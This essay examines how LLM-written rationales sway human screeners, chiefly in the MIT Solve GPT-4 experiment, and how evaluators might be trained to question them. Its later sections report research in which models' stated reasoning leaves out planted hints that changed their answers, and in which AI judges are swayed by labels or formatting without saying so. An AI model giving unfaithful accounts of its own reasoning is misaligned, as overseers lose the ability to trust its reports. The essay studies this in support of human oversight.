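# Training human evaluators to question the reasons AI models give for their recommendations

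## What evaluators are asked to do with AI recommendations

Organisations that choose among many applications, proposals, essays or patients have begun to give their evaluators a second opinion from a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. The evaluators judge each case and make the final decision. The model supplies a verdict, such as "pass" or "fail", and often a rationale, a short written statement of reasons. A verdict without reasons is called a black-box recommendation. In a field experiment at MIT Solve, a competition for social ventures, written rationales swayed screeners most on matters of judgment. After that experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) proposed training evaluators to question such rationales.

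Research funders disagree about whether AI should have any role in deciding which proposals to fund. The European Research Council (ERC), a large public funder of science, forbids its reviewers to ask an AI system for any view of a proposal's merit. The ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) extends the ban to private models on reviewers' own computers. By contrast, the organisers of a British cybersecurity call funded by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funder, used AI to reject half the applications before any person had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Ten days later, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE, the body behind the call, would look again at every application after a backlash. A middle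 option is for a person to make the decision with the model's opinion in view. Science Europe's *Research evaluation in the era of AI*, on a September 2026 workshop of more than 40 research organisations, lists AI-assisted screening among the experimental measures that funders are exploring.

In an invented example, a screener at a small foundation has forty applications to review. She opens one for a text-message service that reminds patients of rural clinics to take their tuberculosis drugs, and she thinks it is decent. Her screen shows an AI recommendation of "fail", with the reasons underneath: the idea is promising, but there is little evidence that clinics want it, the plan for growth is vague, and an outside reviewer's time would be better spent elsewhere. She has a few minutes to decide whether the application has weaknesses she missed or the explanation only makes it sound as though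 it does.

### Where the verdict and the reasons come from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking a likely continuation of the text so far based on patterns it learned in training. To use a model for screening, someone writes a prompt containing the criterion, an example or two of past decisions, and the application. With the MIT Solve prompt, GPT-4 first reasoned step by step and then gave a percentage chance that the application met the criterion. The organisers wanted to screen out more than half the entries, so the researchers counted anything under 75% as a fail. They call this cut-off somewhat arbitrary and warn that the percentages are not true probabilities.

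The model generates its rationale and verdict in a single run of text. The rationale comes first, so it influences the number that follows. But it is not a record of the computation, and the considerations it gives may not be the ones that affected the number. Lane and colleagues go further and claim that GPT-4 does not properly reason at all. Evaluators don't need to accept that claim. It is enough for them to know that a fluent rationale can accompany a sound verdict or a faulty one.

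At MIT Solve, the prompt told the model to pass only applications that clearly met the criterion. A screener who reads a severe explanation may attribute all of its severity to the application, when part of it comes from that instruction.

An evaluator can easily make that mistake if she imagines that whoever wrote the paragraph read the application as a person would. Anthropomorphising means attributing human mental states or ways of thinking to a machine, and Lane and colleagues warn that users may credit language models with more intelligence than the models have. The habit works well enough with a human colleague, because writing a specific, orderly paragraph about an application takes a person some effort. The paragraph is therefore decent evidence that the colleague read the application and formed a view. A model can generate such a paragraph very easily, so it is much weaker evidence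 of care.

### Facts and judgments

A person can check an objective criterion against facts, while a subjective criterion rests on judgment. MIT Solve screens applications on five criteria, which its staff classified as objective or subjective in interviews with the researchers. They called three objective, namely whether the project has at least a prototype, addresses the challenge question, and runs on technology. The two they called subjective were whether the application is complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it is good enough for an outside reviewer to spend time on.

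The line between objective and subjective criteria is less clear than it looks. Staff classed completeness and intelligibility as subjective, though the prompt told the model to fail any application not written in English, which anyone can check. They classed addressing the challenge question as objective, though two sensible people could disagree about it. Still, the distinction matters when a verdict is wrong.

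If the model's "fail" rests on the claim that no product exists yet, the screener can check the application's section on current users and might find 400 patients in two districts, which refutes the verdict. If the "fail" rests on quality, she has nothing comparable to check. The model was instructed to answer no on that criterion if reviewing the application would be "a waste of an external Reviewer's time", and she can disagree with that judgment but can't refute it with anything in the application.

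The screener's disagreement with the model proves little, because people often disagree about merit. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, compared scores for 2,267 British grant applications. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none, the scores of individual reviewers correlated with one another at only 0.24 on average, and those of funding panel members at 0.38. A modest open model, Gemma 3 27B, correlated with individual reviewers at 0.19. So if the screener and the model disagree about quality, they differ roughly as much as two reviewers would, and there is no agreed answer to show which of them erred.

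A rationale on a subjective criterion may still contain factual claims that an evaluator can check. "The plan for growth is vague" is a judgment, but "the budget has no money for text messages" is a factual claim, and it is false if the budget has a line for them. The verdict may still be defensible, but the evaluator then has a reason to disregard that argument.

### Accepting too much and accepting too little

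Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it against other evidence. The term applies even when the advice is correct, so a screener who approves forty correct verdicts without reading them shows automation bias despite making no mistakes. Over-reliance is the mistake of accepting a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance is the mistake of rejecting a correct one.

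Even a careful reader who checks everything can over-rely on an AI by missing a subtle error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, including the errors. The workers caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. Every item in the task had a correct answer, and telling the workers to look harder would probably not have closed the gap, because they lacked knowledge of the rules.

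Automation bias is harder to diagnose when nobody knows the correct answer. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses the example of fairness in hiring. People's understanding of the fair outcome can change, and without a fixed standard it is hard to establish that a machine unduly influenced the person overseeing it.

A training course shouldn't be judged only by how many wrong recommendations its graduates catch, because an evaluator can catch every one by rejecting everything. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who are developing a commercial test of AI skills, make this point in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*: "A test that scores only hits rewards suspicion", where a hit is an error caught. They address this by placing true but surprising statements alongside the errors and marking people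 down for flagging the true ones.

In the emissions study, workers with a low opinion of AI caught more errors but also "corrected" more figures that were already right. They still scored higher overall, but four of the seven scored figures were wrong, and a test with that many errors favours sceptics. In an office where the model is usually right, the same distrust could easily introduce more errors than it removes.

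### Telling sound advice from faulty

A course should improve discrimination, meaning how well an evaluator tells sound recommendations from faulty ones. This is different from how often she accepts recommendations overall. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory, a way of analysing how people pick out something real from a noisy background. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who oversee AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring AI as a signal detection task, and lists poor training among the reasons overseers miss cues.

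The idea is that each recommendation leaves the evaluator with an impression of how sound it is. Sound advice tends to leave a better impression than faulty advice, but the impressions vary and the two ranges overlap. She accepts whatever falls above some cut-off. A suspicious mood raises the cut-off, and she then accepts less of everything. Skill moves the two ranges apart. The usual measure of that separation is d' (say "d-prime"):

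d' = z(share of sound advice accepted) − z(share of faulty advice accepted)

The function z takes a share and gives the point on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has that share of the area to its left. For example, z of 50% is 0, z of 84% is about 1 and z of 16% is about −1. This stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 89% to 99% counts for over four times as much as going from 50% to 60%, which is fair because the last few cases are the hard ones. Shares of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite z, so testers move them slightly towards 50%. A d' of 0 means that the evaluator accepts faulty advice as readily as sound advice.

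Take an invented evaluator who sees 100 sound and 100 faulty recommendations, and two courses that she might attend.

| | Sound advice accepted | Faulty advice accepted | Right decisions out of 200 | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any course | 85% | 70% | 115 | 0.51 |
| After a course that only makes her suspicious | 65% | 50% | 115 | 0.39 |
| After a course that teaches her to spot faults | 85% | 45% | 140 | 1.16 |

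The evaluator catches 30 faults before training, 50 after the course in suspicion and 55 after the course in spotting faults. Counting only the faults she catches makes both courses look successful, but the course in suspicion leaves her total of right decisions unchanged and slightly lowers her d'. If she had only raised her cut-off, with no change in skill, she would have accepted about 70% of the sound advice at that level of strictness, but she accepts 65%. If nine in ten recommendations were sound, she would make 159 right decisions out of 200 before either course, 127 after the course in suspicion and 164 after the course in spotting faults.

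An experiment with real people found something close to the suspicious pattern. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely*, gave 400 people hard logic questions, let them answer alone, then showed them advice from GPT-4o that was right about half the time. For some of them, the screen highlighted words that the model had generated with low probability. Among people whose first answer differed from the advice, highlighting raised the rejection of wrong advice from 44% to 62% and lowered the use of good advice from 66% to 52%, though the fall was not statistically significant and may be partly noise. Using the pooled shares in the formula, d' rises from roughly 0.26 to 0.36, a small gain for such a large change in behaviour. Compared with the bare advice, adding a sentence that reminded people to verify the answer, without highlighting, raised the rejection of wrong advice from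 44% to 56% and the use of good advice from 66% to 71% (a d' of about 0.70). When the task was to guess the number of beans in a jar, none of the methods made people's reliance more appropriate.

Advice can also shift a person's cut-off without her noticing. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment in which 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Seeing an AI recommendation made people readier to say the theme was present, and the shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. The recommendations had no significant effect on d', which here measures how well people told real themes from false ones, not how well they told sound advice from faulty advice. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their knowledge made no difference to where they set the cut-off.

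Strictness can still be the right policy. Peh and colleagues give a formula for the best cut-off, which depends on how common faulty advice is and how much harm each kind of error does. A screener who wrongly accepts a "fail" may end a good project's chances, while one who wrongly overrules it wastes an hour of a reviewer's time, so a foundation might well want screeners to doubt every "fail" more than every "pass". A one-line instruction could probably achieve much of that. A course has to justify its expense by raising d', and computing d' requires knowing which recommendations are sound. This is easy enough with prototypes, but with "good enough to deserve a review", testers need a stand-in for the right answer, such as errors they plant in the rationale themselves.

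## The field experiment behind the proposal

MIT Solve drew over 2,200 applications for its 2024 challenges. Its staff normally reject about half before any outside judge reads them. Two people screen each application separately and confer only if they disagree. The staff no longer had enough time to screen so many applications, so MIT Solve worked with Lane and colleagues to find out whether advice from GPT-4 would help screeners, and whether including reasons with the advice made a difference.

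### The set-up

The researchers randomly selected 48 of the 531 applications to that year's Global Health Equity Challenge. They ran GPT-4 five times on each, once per screening criterion, and each run produced a percentage and a rationale of around 200 words. An application needed at least 75% on every criterion to pass, and 20 did. Of the other 28, GPT-4 failed 11 on objective criteria and 17 on subjective ones.

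In all, 228 people screened these applications. The 72 "experts" were MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates, so "expert" here means someone with a tie to the competition, not necessarily someone who knows about health care. The 156 "community screeners" were 113 business undergraduates at the University of Washington and 43 students and recent graduates from a programme for people who were the first in their families to go to college.

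The experiment had three conditions. In the first, screeners saw only the application. In the second, they also saw GPT-4's black-box verdict on each criterion, and in the third, they saw the application with both the verdicts and the rationales. Each person worked under two of the three conditions, in random order, and judged between 5 and 15 applications in each. A timer counted down from two and a half minutes for every application. Screeners passed or failed each application and named a criterion for each failure. This produced 3,002 decisions, or about 21 per application in each condition.

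All screeners, including those who saw no recommendation, could open an AI-written summary of the application, so "unaided" here only means without a recommendation. Most people need more than half a minute to read a 200-word rationale, yet decisions took about as long with rationales as without. Screeners who read the rationales presumably spent less time on the application.

### How far the advice moved people

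Unaided screeners passed 68% of applications. Those who saw a black-box verdict passed 62%, and those who also saw a rationale passed 57%. GPT-4 itself passed 42%, so its advice moved screeners closer to its own stricter judgements. Agreement with GPT-4 rose from 54% among unaided screeners to 73% with black-box verdicts and 75% with rationales. Adding rationales to the verdicts therefore made little difference to overall agreement, and their additional effect came entirely from one group of applications.

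| GPT-4's recommendation | Applications | Passed by unaided screeners | Passed with black-box verdict | Passed with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 20 | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on objective criteria | 11 | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Fail on subjective criteria | 17 | 76% | 56% | 44% |

Unaided screeners passed 76% of the applications that GPT-4 failed on subjective grounds. Seeing a black-box "fail" lowered that rate by 20 percentage points, and seeing a "fail" with a rationale lowered it by 32. The 12-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006), and it hardly changes when the researchers adjust for differences between applications and between screeners. For applications that GPT-4 failed on objective grounds, a black-box "fail" lowered the pass rate by 23 points and a "fail" with a rationale lowered it by 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

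The experiment supports the conclusion that people check the facts when they can and rely on the text when they can't, but less firmly than the table suggests. The researchers randomised whether a screener saw a rationale, but they could not randomise the criterion on which GPT-4 failed an application, so the objective and subjective fails may differ in other ways. For one thing, the pass rate had less room to fall on the objective fails. A black-box verdict had already brought it down to 18%, and a rationale could hardly have lowered it by another 12 points. Screeners were still passing over half of the subjective fails.

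The main result also rests on just 17 applications to a single competition, though many people judged each one. The model was a version of GPT-4 from early 2024. Current models are far more capable, and nobody knows whether their reasons would sway screeners more, or whether their verdicts would be good enough to justify that added influence.

GPT-4's advice swayed experts about as much as it swayed community screeners. On subjective fails, a black-box verdict lowered the experts' pass rate by 12 points, and a verdict with a rationale lowered it by 27. For community screeners the drops were 23 and 34. Experts may have been a little more resistant to the advice in general, though the difference between the groups is not statistically significant. Adding the rationale to the verdict lowered the pass rate by a further 14 points for experts and 11 for community screeners, so there is no sign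 that experience with the competition made people less susceptible to the written reasons.

When GPT-4 instead recommended a pass and gave its reasons, community screeners became 16 points more likely to pass the application, while experts' pass rate barely changed (3 points, not statistically significant). Experts may have been better at discounting praise, or they may have had less room to increase their pass rate because they already passed more of these applications without help.

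### A strict model and no true answer

If a screener would have passed an application on her own but fails it after reading GPT-4's reasons, she may have made a mistake or avoided one, and pass rates can't show which.

Arguably, the rationales did some good. Unaided screeners passed about two thirds of the applications, although MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half. Interviews with staff suggested that people give an application the benefit of the doubt unless they see a clear reason to reject it, and Lane and colleagues point out that an organisation with limited room in the next round can't do that indefinitely. By this standard, a pass rate of 57% is better than one of 68%. *The Future of Decision-Making*, Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the experiment for managers, presents the extra strictness as a benefit and calls it rigour.

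The researchers applied the 75% threshold after GPT-4 had written its rationales. If they had chosen 60%, some of the fails could have become passes with the same rationales. An application that scored 74% for quality and higher on everything else got the same "fail" as one that scored 10%. So a screener who finds the criticism convincing may have learned about real weaknesses, but she has learned little about whether they are bad enough for a rejection, which is what she has to decide on the quality criterion.

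Lane and colleagues acknowledge that this design built in some disagreement between people and the model, and that the results might differ with more or less disagreement. Distinguishing over-reliance from a sensible change of mind requires some independent opinion of which applications were good.

### Did the screeners choose better?

The researchers had MIT Solve judges rate the applications on fit with the challenge, innovativeness, feasibility and impact. Each judge rated six of the 48. The researchers then compared the ratings of applications that screeners passed with the ratings of those they failed. If screeners choose well, the applications they pass should have clearly higher ratings.

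On impact, the applications that unaided screeners passed scored 0.21 points higher than those they failed. The gap was 0.36 points when screeners saw black-box verdicts and 0.29 when they saw rationales. In the same order, the gaps were 0.15, 0.37 and 0.31 on innovativeness, and 0.26, 0.42 and 0.44 on feasibility.

In their working paper, first released in August 2024, Lane and colleagues conclude that black-box advice led to better selections than either no advice or advice with reasons. Their data support only the first comparison. Both kinds of advice led to better selections than no advice, but the differences between the two are small enough to be due to chance, and advice with reasons did slightly better on feasibility.

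*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper on the same experiment, reaches a conclusion that fits these numbers better. Both forms of advice improved on unaided screening, but rationales made people comply more without further improving their choices. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues also warn that rationales may lead people to reject unconventional ideas with high potential.

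Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, quantified that danger in an interview for ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, a business school podcast. When GPT-4 failed applications that experts rated highly, he said, evaluators overrode a black-box "fail" 80% of the time, but a "fail" with a rationale only 40% of the time. He did not say how many applications this covers. The 40-point drop is more than three times the gap for subjective fails as a whole, so the figures probably come from a handful of applications, and such examples are easy to find after the fact.

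The newest version, which reached the press in August and September 2026, is harder on rationales. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the researchers as finding that black-box recommendations improve decision quality and that narrative explanations do not. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a post by a technology consultancy, the benchmark is now the judgment of four experts. With rationales, evaluators passed fewer applications that the experts would have rejected, but they also rejected "substantially" more that the experts would have advanced. (Both articles describe all 228 participants as experienced evaluators, though about half were undergraduates.)

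In signal detection terms, this looks like a shift in the cut-off, since evaluators became more willing to reject good applications as well as bad ones. The researchers call it a "productive override" when an evaluator rightly goes against faulty advice. Wright quotes them as saying that rationales suppress these overrides by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

Four experts' judgments are a more reliable standard than one expert's, but they don't establish the right answer. The British grant reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.24. If MIT Solve's experts agree no better than that, the averages of two panels of four would correlate at about 0.56, according to the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability grows as more raters are pooled. A second panel could therefore reclassify a fair number of the "mistakes".

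That kind of noise affects all three conditions, so it doesn't ruin the comparison between them. The panel's strictness is a bigger worry, because whether a shift towards rejection counts as a loss overall depends on how many applications the panel would have let through. With the same decisions, the rationales would look harmful if the four experts were lenient but could look helpful if they were severe.

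### Mouse clicks and "AI interaction expertise"

Lane and colleagues also asked whether some screeners engaged more critically with the advice. They measured engagement by counting mouse clicks, which they logged in every session except the one with MIT Solve's own staff. According to their August 2024 abstract, deeper engagement led to more overrides of GPT-4 on objective fails, particularly when screeners had a rationale, and to more agreement with GPT-4 on subjective fails, particularly when they had only a black-box verdict.

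The finding about overrides is weaker than it sounds. On objective fails, unaided screeners who clicked more were less likely to pass the application, with a coefficient of −0.394 on the logarithm of clicks. For screeners with a rationale, the researchers estimate that this coefficient was 0.285 higher. That leaves −0.109, which is still below zero. So within the rationale condition, those who clicked more were not more likely to overrule GPT-4's "fail". Clicking just went with a smaller drop in passes than it did among unaided screeners. (Lane and colleagues also interpret these coefficients as changes in odds, although they describe their models as linear, and in a linear model a coefficient is a change in probability.)

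Even a stronger pattern would only be a correlation, because nobody assigned screeners to click more or less. A screener who already doubts a verdict may click more to look for grounds to reject it, and screeners may all click more when an application is confusing. The count also includes clicks anywhere on the screen, so it doesn't show whether a screener was studying the application or GPT-4's opinion of it.

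Lane and colleagues nevertheless take the click data as early evidence of a new skill, which they call "AI interaction expertise" and define as "effectively interpreting, questioning, and integrating AI-generated insights into decision-making processes". They distinguish it from knowledge of the field. The experiment did not measure this skill, but the idea is reasonable, and the experts' results give some reason to look for it, since familiarity with the competition did not protect them.

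As further support, Lane and colleagues note that screeners who said they trusted the AI followed it more. They take this as a sign that these screeners lacked the expertise to question it. But the researchers asked about trust after the screening, so screeners may have said they trusted the AI because they had followed its advice. Trust also made no significant difference to how screeners responded to subjective fails, where rationales had their effect.

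The survey asked how often people used generative AI and whether they had used it for decisions before. The researchers used the answers only to check that the people in each condition were similar. They could also have compared frequent users with the rest, as a simple first test of whether practice with AI helps.

### The proposal to train evaluators

Lane and colleagues end the working paper with three suggestions. Designers could make rationales on subjective criteria more tentative, perhaps by presenting several perspectives. They could also let evaluators question the AI and use it as a "sounding board". Organisations could train evaluators to assess AI recommendations critically, especially on subjective criteria. Several screeners wanted to form their own opinion before seeing GPT-4's, and the researchers see merit in that, though it would take more time.

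They say little about what the training should contain. They say a critical element is to highlight "the fundamental differences between human and AI reasoning", particularly for subjective assessments, to prevent "the kind of anthropomorphizing observed in some of our interview ...". They also want evaluators to understand the value and limitations of AI rationales, but they don't outline a course or suggest how an organisation could tell whether one had worked.

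Lane and colleagues interviewed 11 members of MIT Solve's staff, but they quote no response that shows anthropomorphising. Their published interview questions cover trust, accuracy, usefulness and the future of the job, but not what sort of thing the interviewees took GPT-4 to be. A reader therefore can't tell how common the habit was, or whether the people who had it followed rationales more than their colleagues did. The researchers did not interview the students, who made most of the community screeners' decisions.

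The experiment also did not test any training. Every participant got the same 12-minute briefing on the health challenge, the software and the procedure. Participants then practised on three applications from the previous year without recommendations, so they first saw GPT-4's recommendations during the experiment itself. The proposal is an inference in three steps: rationales swayed people, people seemed to misunderstand what a rationale is, and so a better understanding should make them harder to sway. The experiment supports the first step, the second relies on unpublished remarks from a few interviews, and the third is a guess.

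Other explanations could account for what happened, and they have different implications for training. A rationale could point out a real weakness that a hurried reader had missed, in which case she was right to change her mind and needed no correction. Or it could save her the effort of checking, regardless of who or what she thought had written it. She would then need more time or a reason to check, and teaching her how machines differ from people would help little.

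The 2025 conference paper gives a more specific explanation. Lane and colleagues report that agreement rose with the persuasiveness of the rationales and their consistency across criteria, which suggests that evaluators used coherence as a shortcut. GPT-4 assessed the five criteria in separate runs, so a screener who reads five rationales that point the same way may feel that she has five opinions. But the same model produced all five from the same application, under the same instruction to be strict, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five colleagues. A trainer could teach evaluators this without any theory of machine reasoning.

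The researchers' emphasis seems to have moved from training towards design. The abstracts of the working paper and a short 2024 conference paper mention "AI interaction expertise", but the abstract of the 2025 paper does not. In a passage from the newest version, quoted in APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*, the researchers call for "designs that preserve rather than supplant independent human judgment". Okoone lists some designs the researchers want to see tested, such as giving reasons for and against an application, disclosing the model's uncertainty and inviting the evaluator to disagree.

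Design doesn't depend on evaluators remembering a lesson when they have two and a half minutes to work, but an organisation can use training with software it didn't build and can't change. The advice to train staff has already reached managers through the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary, which lists it among the experiment's lessons even though the experiment didn't train anyone to question AI.

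## What tests of models show about their stated reasons

Lane and colleagues want evaluators to learn how human and AI reasoning differ. Experiments show that both people and models sometimes decide for the reasons they give and sometimes make up reasons to fit a decision, so it would be too simple to teach that only models do the latter.

The experiments concern faithfulness, the degree to which a rationale reports what produced the verdict. A faithful rationale can defend a wrong answer, and a model can give a flawless argument for a right answer that it reached some other way, so reading a rationale more carefully doesn't establish whether it is faithful. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes this point about medical AI, where graders check a model's written reasoning against a list. A model can pass every item on the list even if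 its stated reasoning did not cause its answer. To find out whether it did, a tester has to change something and see whether the answer changes too.

### Planting a hint

In the usual test, the tester asks a model a multiple-choice question and notes the answer, say C. She then asks again, adding a line that attributes answer B to a Stanford professor. If the model now answers B, the added line very probably caused the change. She then checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the professor. If it doesn't, the reasons given for B omit the probable cause of the change.

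Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they planted cues, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert, which changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. Developers have since trained models, called reasoning models, to write out long "thinking" before they answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested two of these with six kinds of hint. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

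Young tested 12 downloadable models with the same six kinds of hint. The share of hint-driven answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. By type of hint, the share was lowest, at 35.5%, for hints that pointed to an earlier answer. The developer's training methods predicted the rate better than the model's size did. The rates also depend on how the cases are classified, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A course that taught "three quarters of AI explanations hide the real reason" would be generalizing from one model's 2025 result on exam questions with planted hints.

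A further problem is that evaluators usually read a short rationale, not the thinking behind it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where the model had given the wrong answer the hint suggested, and searched both kinds of text for words that referred to the hint.

| | Visible answer mentions the hint | Visible answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
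| Thinking omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the best score in Young's first study, 89.9%, yet in 92.5% of its cases here the hint appeared in the thinking and not in the answer. Some of this gap is probably because answers are far shorter than thinking. The word search may also exaggerate it, because words such as "pattern" and "source" can appear in a long text for unrelated reasons. And a few of the wrong answers may be mistakes the model would have made without any hint. Even so, the rationale a screener sees is more like the visible answer than the thinking, and two thirds of the visible answers left the hint out.

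Models also give unfaithful reasoning when testers plant nothing in the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes research in which testers asked frontier models to make the same comparison in both directions. A model may answer yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?" and give reasoning each time. At least one of the two chains of reasoning must be unsound.

### What an omission proves

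In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test counts an explanation as false when it is only incomplete. A model's computation consists of a vast number of small operations, so any paragraph about it has to leave most of them out.

As in other tests, three small models usually left the hint out of their reasoning, omitting it in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed the answer. The models then made repeated attempts. With the professor hint, one model had a roughly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts, though the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when the hints were in the formatting or in hidden data fields. Some of the omissions therefore look like brevity, but others persist however many times the model writes its reasons.

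Zaman and Srivastava also replaced the reasoning with three dots and asked for the answer again. If the answer changes, the reasoning must have influenced it. In many of their settings, the answer changed in more than 20% of the cases that the hint test had marked as unfaithful, and in one setting it changed in 60%. A separate analysis found that part of a hint's influence can pass through reasoning that never mentions the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to write mostly about the merits of B, and those sentences then make B the more likely answer.

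The same thing could happen in screening. At MIT Solve, GPT-4 wrote its rationale before its percentage. Suppose that clumsy English in an application led it to write a paragraph criticizing the market evidence, and that this paragraph then lowered the percentage. A screener who showed that the market evidence was fine would have refuted a reason that did lower the score, but she would not learn that the English had prompted the criticism. She should check the stated reasons without assuming that the list is complete.

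The influence of written reasoning on a model's answer varies. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests this by inserting errors into a model's reasoning and measuring the effect on what follows, and concludes that the influence depends on the difficulty of the task. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) similarly reports that written reasoning affects the answer more on computationally heavy problems and in models trained for reasoning, while larger models without that training often answer without relying on it. Rating a two-page application is probably easier than a long calculation. If so, GPT-4's rationales may have influenced its scores less than their position suggests, but that is a guess.

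### Models as judges of quality

The trouble at MIT Solve was with criteria that, unlike exam questions, have no correct answers. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models, most of them now well behind the frontier, to choose the better text in each of 200 pairs, half of them explanations of factual matters and half creative writing. They gave each text an invented label, such as a date ("written in 1950" or "written in 2025") or a note that the author was educated or uneducated, and then swapped the labels.

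On average, swapping the labels moved the verdicts by about 18 percentage points on the explanations and 23 on the creative writing. The models' rationales mentioned the labels in 10% of cases on the explanations but in only 2% on the creative writing, where the labels had somewhat more influence.

That contrast is suggestive, but I would not build a course on it alone.

Two of the six models produced most of the mentions on the explanations. A date may also be relevant to a factual explanation, which can become outdated, so a judge that uses the date there has a defensible reason to cite it. Gender labels had almost no effect on either kind of text, and ethnicity labels had little.

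In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) attached true, false and meaningless labels to summaries that a model was scoring, and found that the labels influenced both its verdicts and its explanations. The effect shrank markedly when the model first had to write notes on each criterion, with supporting passages, and then score from those notes alone without editing them. An organisation that buys screening software could ask for this procedure.

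Some older warnings about AI judges now need revision, including the warning that they favour whichever text comes first. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models and found that the first text's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.2 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model. Small, cheap models deviated most. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found almost no effect of order in five models. Order also matters less to a screener whose software rates one application at a time.

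Formatting may matter more. Soumik showed the judges the same content in two versions, one in plain prose and one with headings and bullet points. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing the formatted version, four of the five models scored between 0.40 and 0.76. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while those four models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Wording can have a similar effect, and Tapwal and colleagues cite earlier research in which models marked down expressions of uncertainty but people did not. A model that did this would penalise an applicant for being candid about risks.

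The two studies report different results on length, but both can be right because they tested different things. Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers, which differ in many ways, and found practically no correlation between length and verdict in any of their models. Soumik isolated the effect of padding by expanding answers to nearly three times their length. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred the padded versions, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the short ones, so only some models favor longer text.

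The evidence that models prefer their own writing is also mixed. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that models which judge text and images together gave their own output higher scores. Soumik found that judges did not uniformly favor models from their own family. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) found that a Gemini judge was slightly harsher on models of its own generation.

A model can also give different verdicts on the same case when it is run again. Norman and colleagues report that most judges were highly consistent across repeated runs with the randomness setting at zero, but they cite earlier studies in which the share of repeated verdicts fell as low as 70% at a higher setting. At MIT Solve, a second run might have turned some fails into passes. Consistency doesn't prove quality either, since the most consistent model that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B, was also the one most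 affected by order.

### People misreport their reasons too

Psychologists tested the reasons people give for their choices long before anyone tested models by planting hints in prompts. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977. Shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and picked the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position. Instead, they cited differences between the stockings that didn't exist.

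Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues later swapped people's choices. Participants picked the more attractive of two faces, and in 3 of 15 rounds the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, people did not point out 87% of the swaps at the time, and some cited features that only the face they had rejected had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that comparisons of the language people used found no significant difference between their reasons for real and swapped choices.

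Wu tried this on a task much closer to an evaluator's. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers, chose the better one in each pair and explained their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected answer in place of the chosen one. They failed to report 91% of these swaps.

The swap experiments may be weaker evidence about self-knowledge than they seem. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, measured people's pupils during similar experiments. Pupils widened after swaps whether or not the person objected, and participants often revealed later that they had noticed and kept quiet. This suggests that people often know what they chose, but it doesn't make their stated reasons more reliable. Someone who knows she picked the other photograph but explains why she picked this one is still giving an unfaithful rationale.

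None of this gives a rate that can be compared with the models' rates, because the tasks are too different. But it does rule out teaching evaluators that human explanations are an honest standard that machine explanations only imitate.

### Whether models only match patterns

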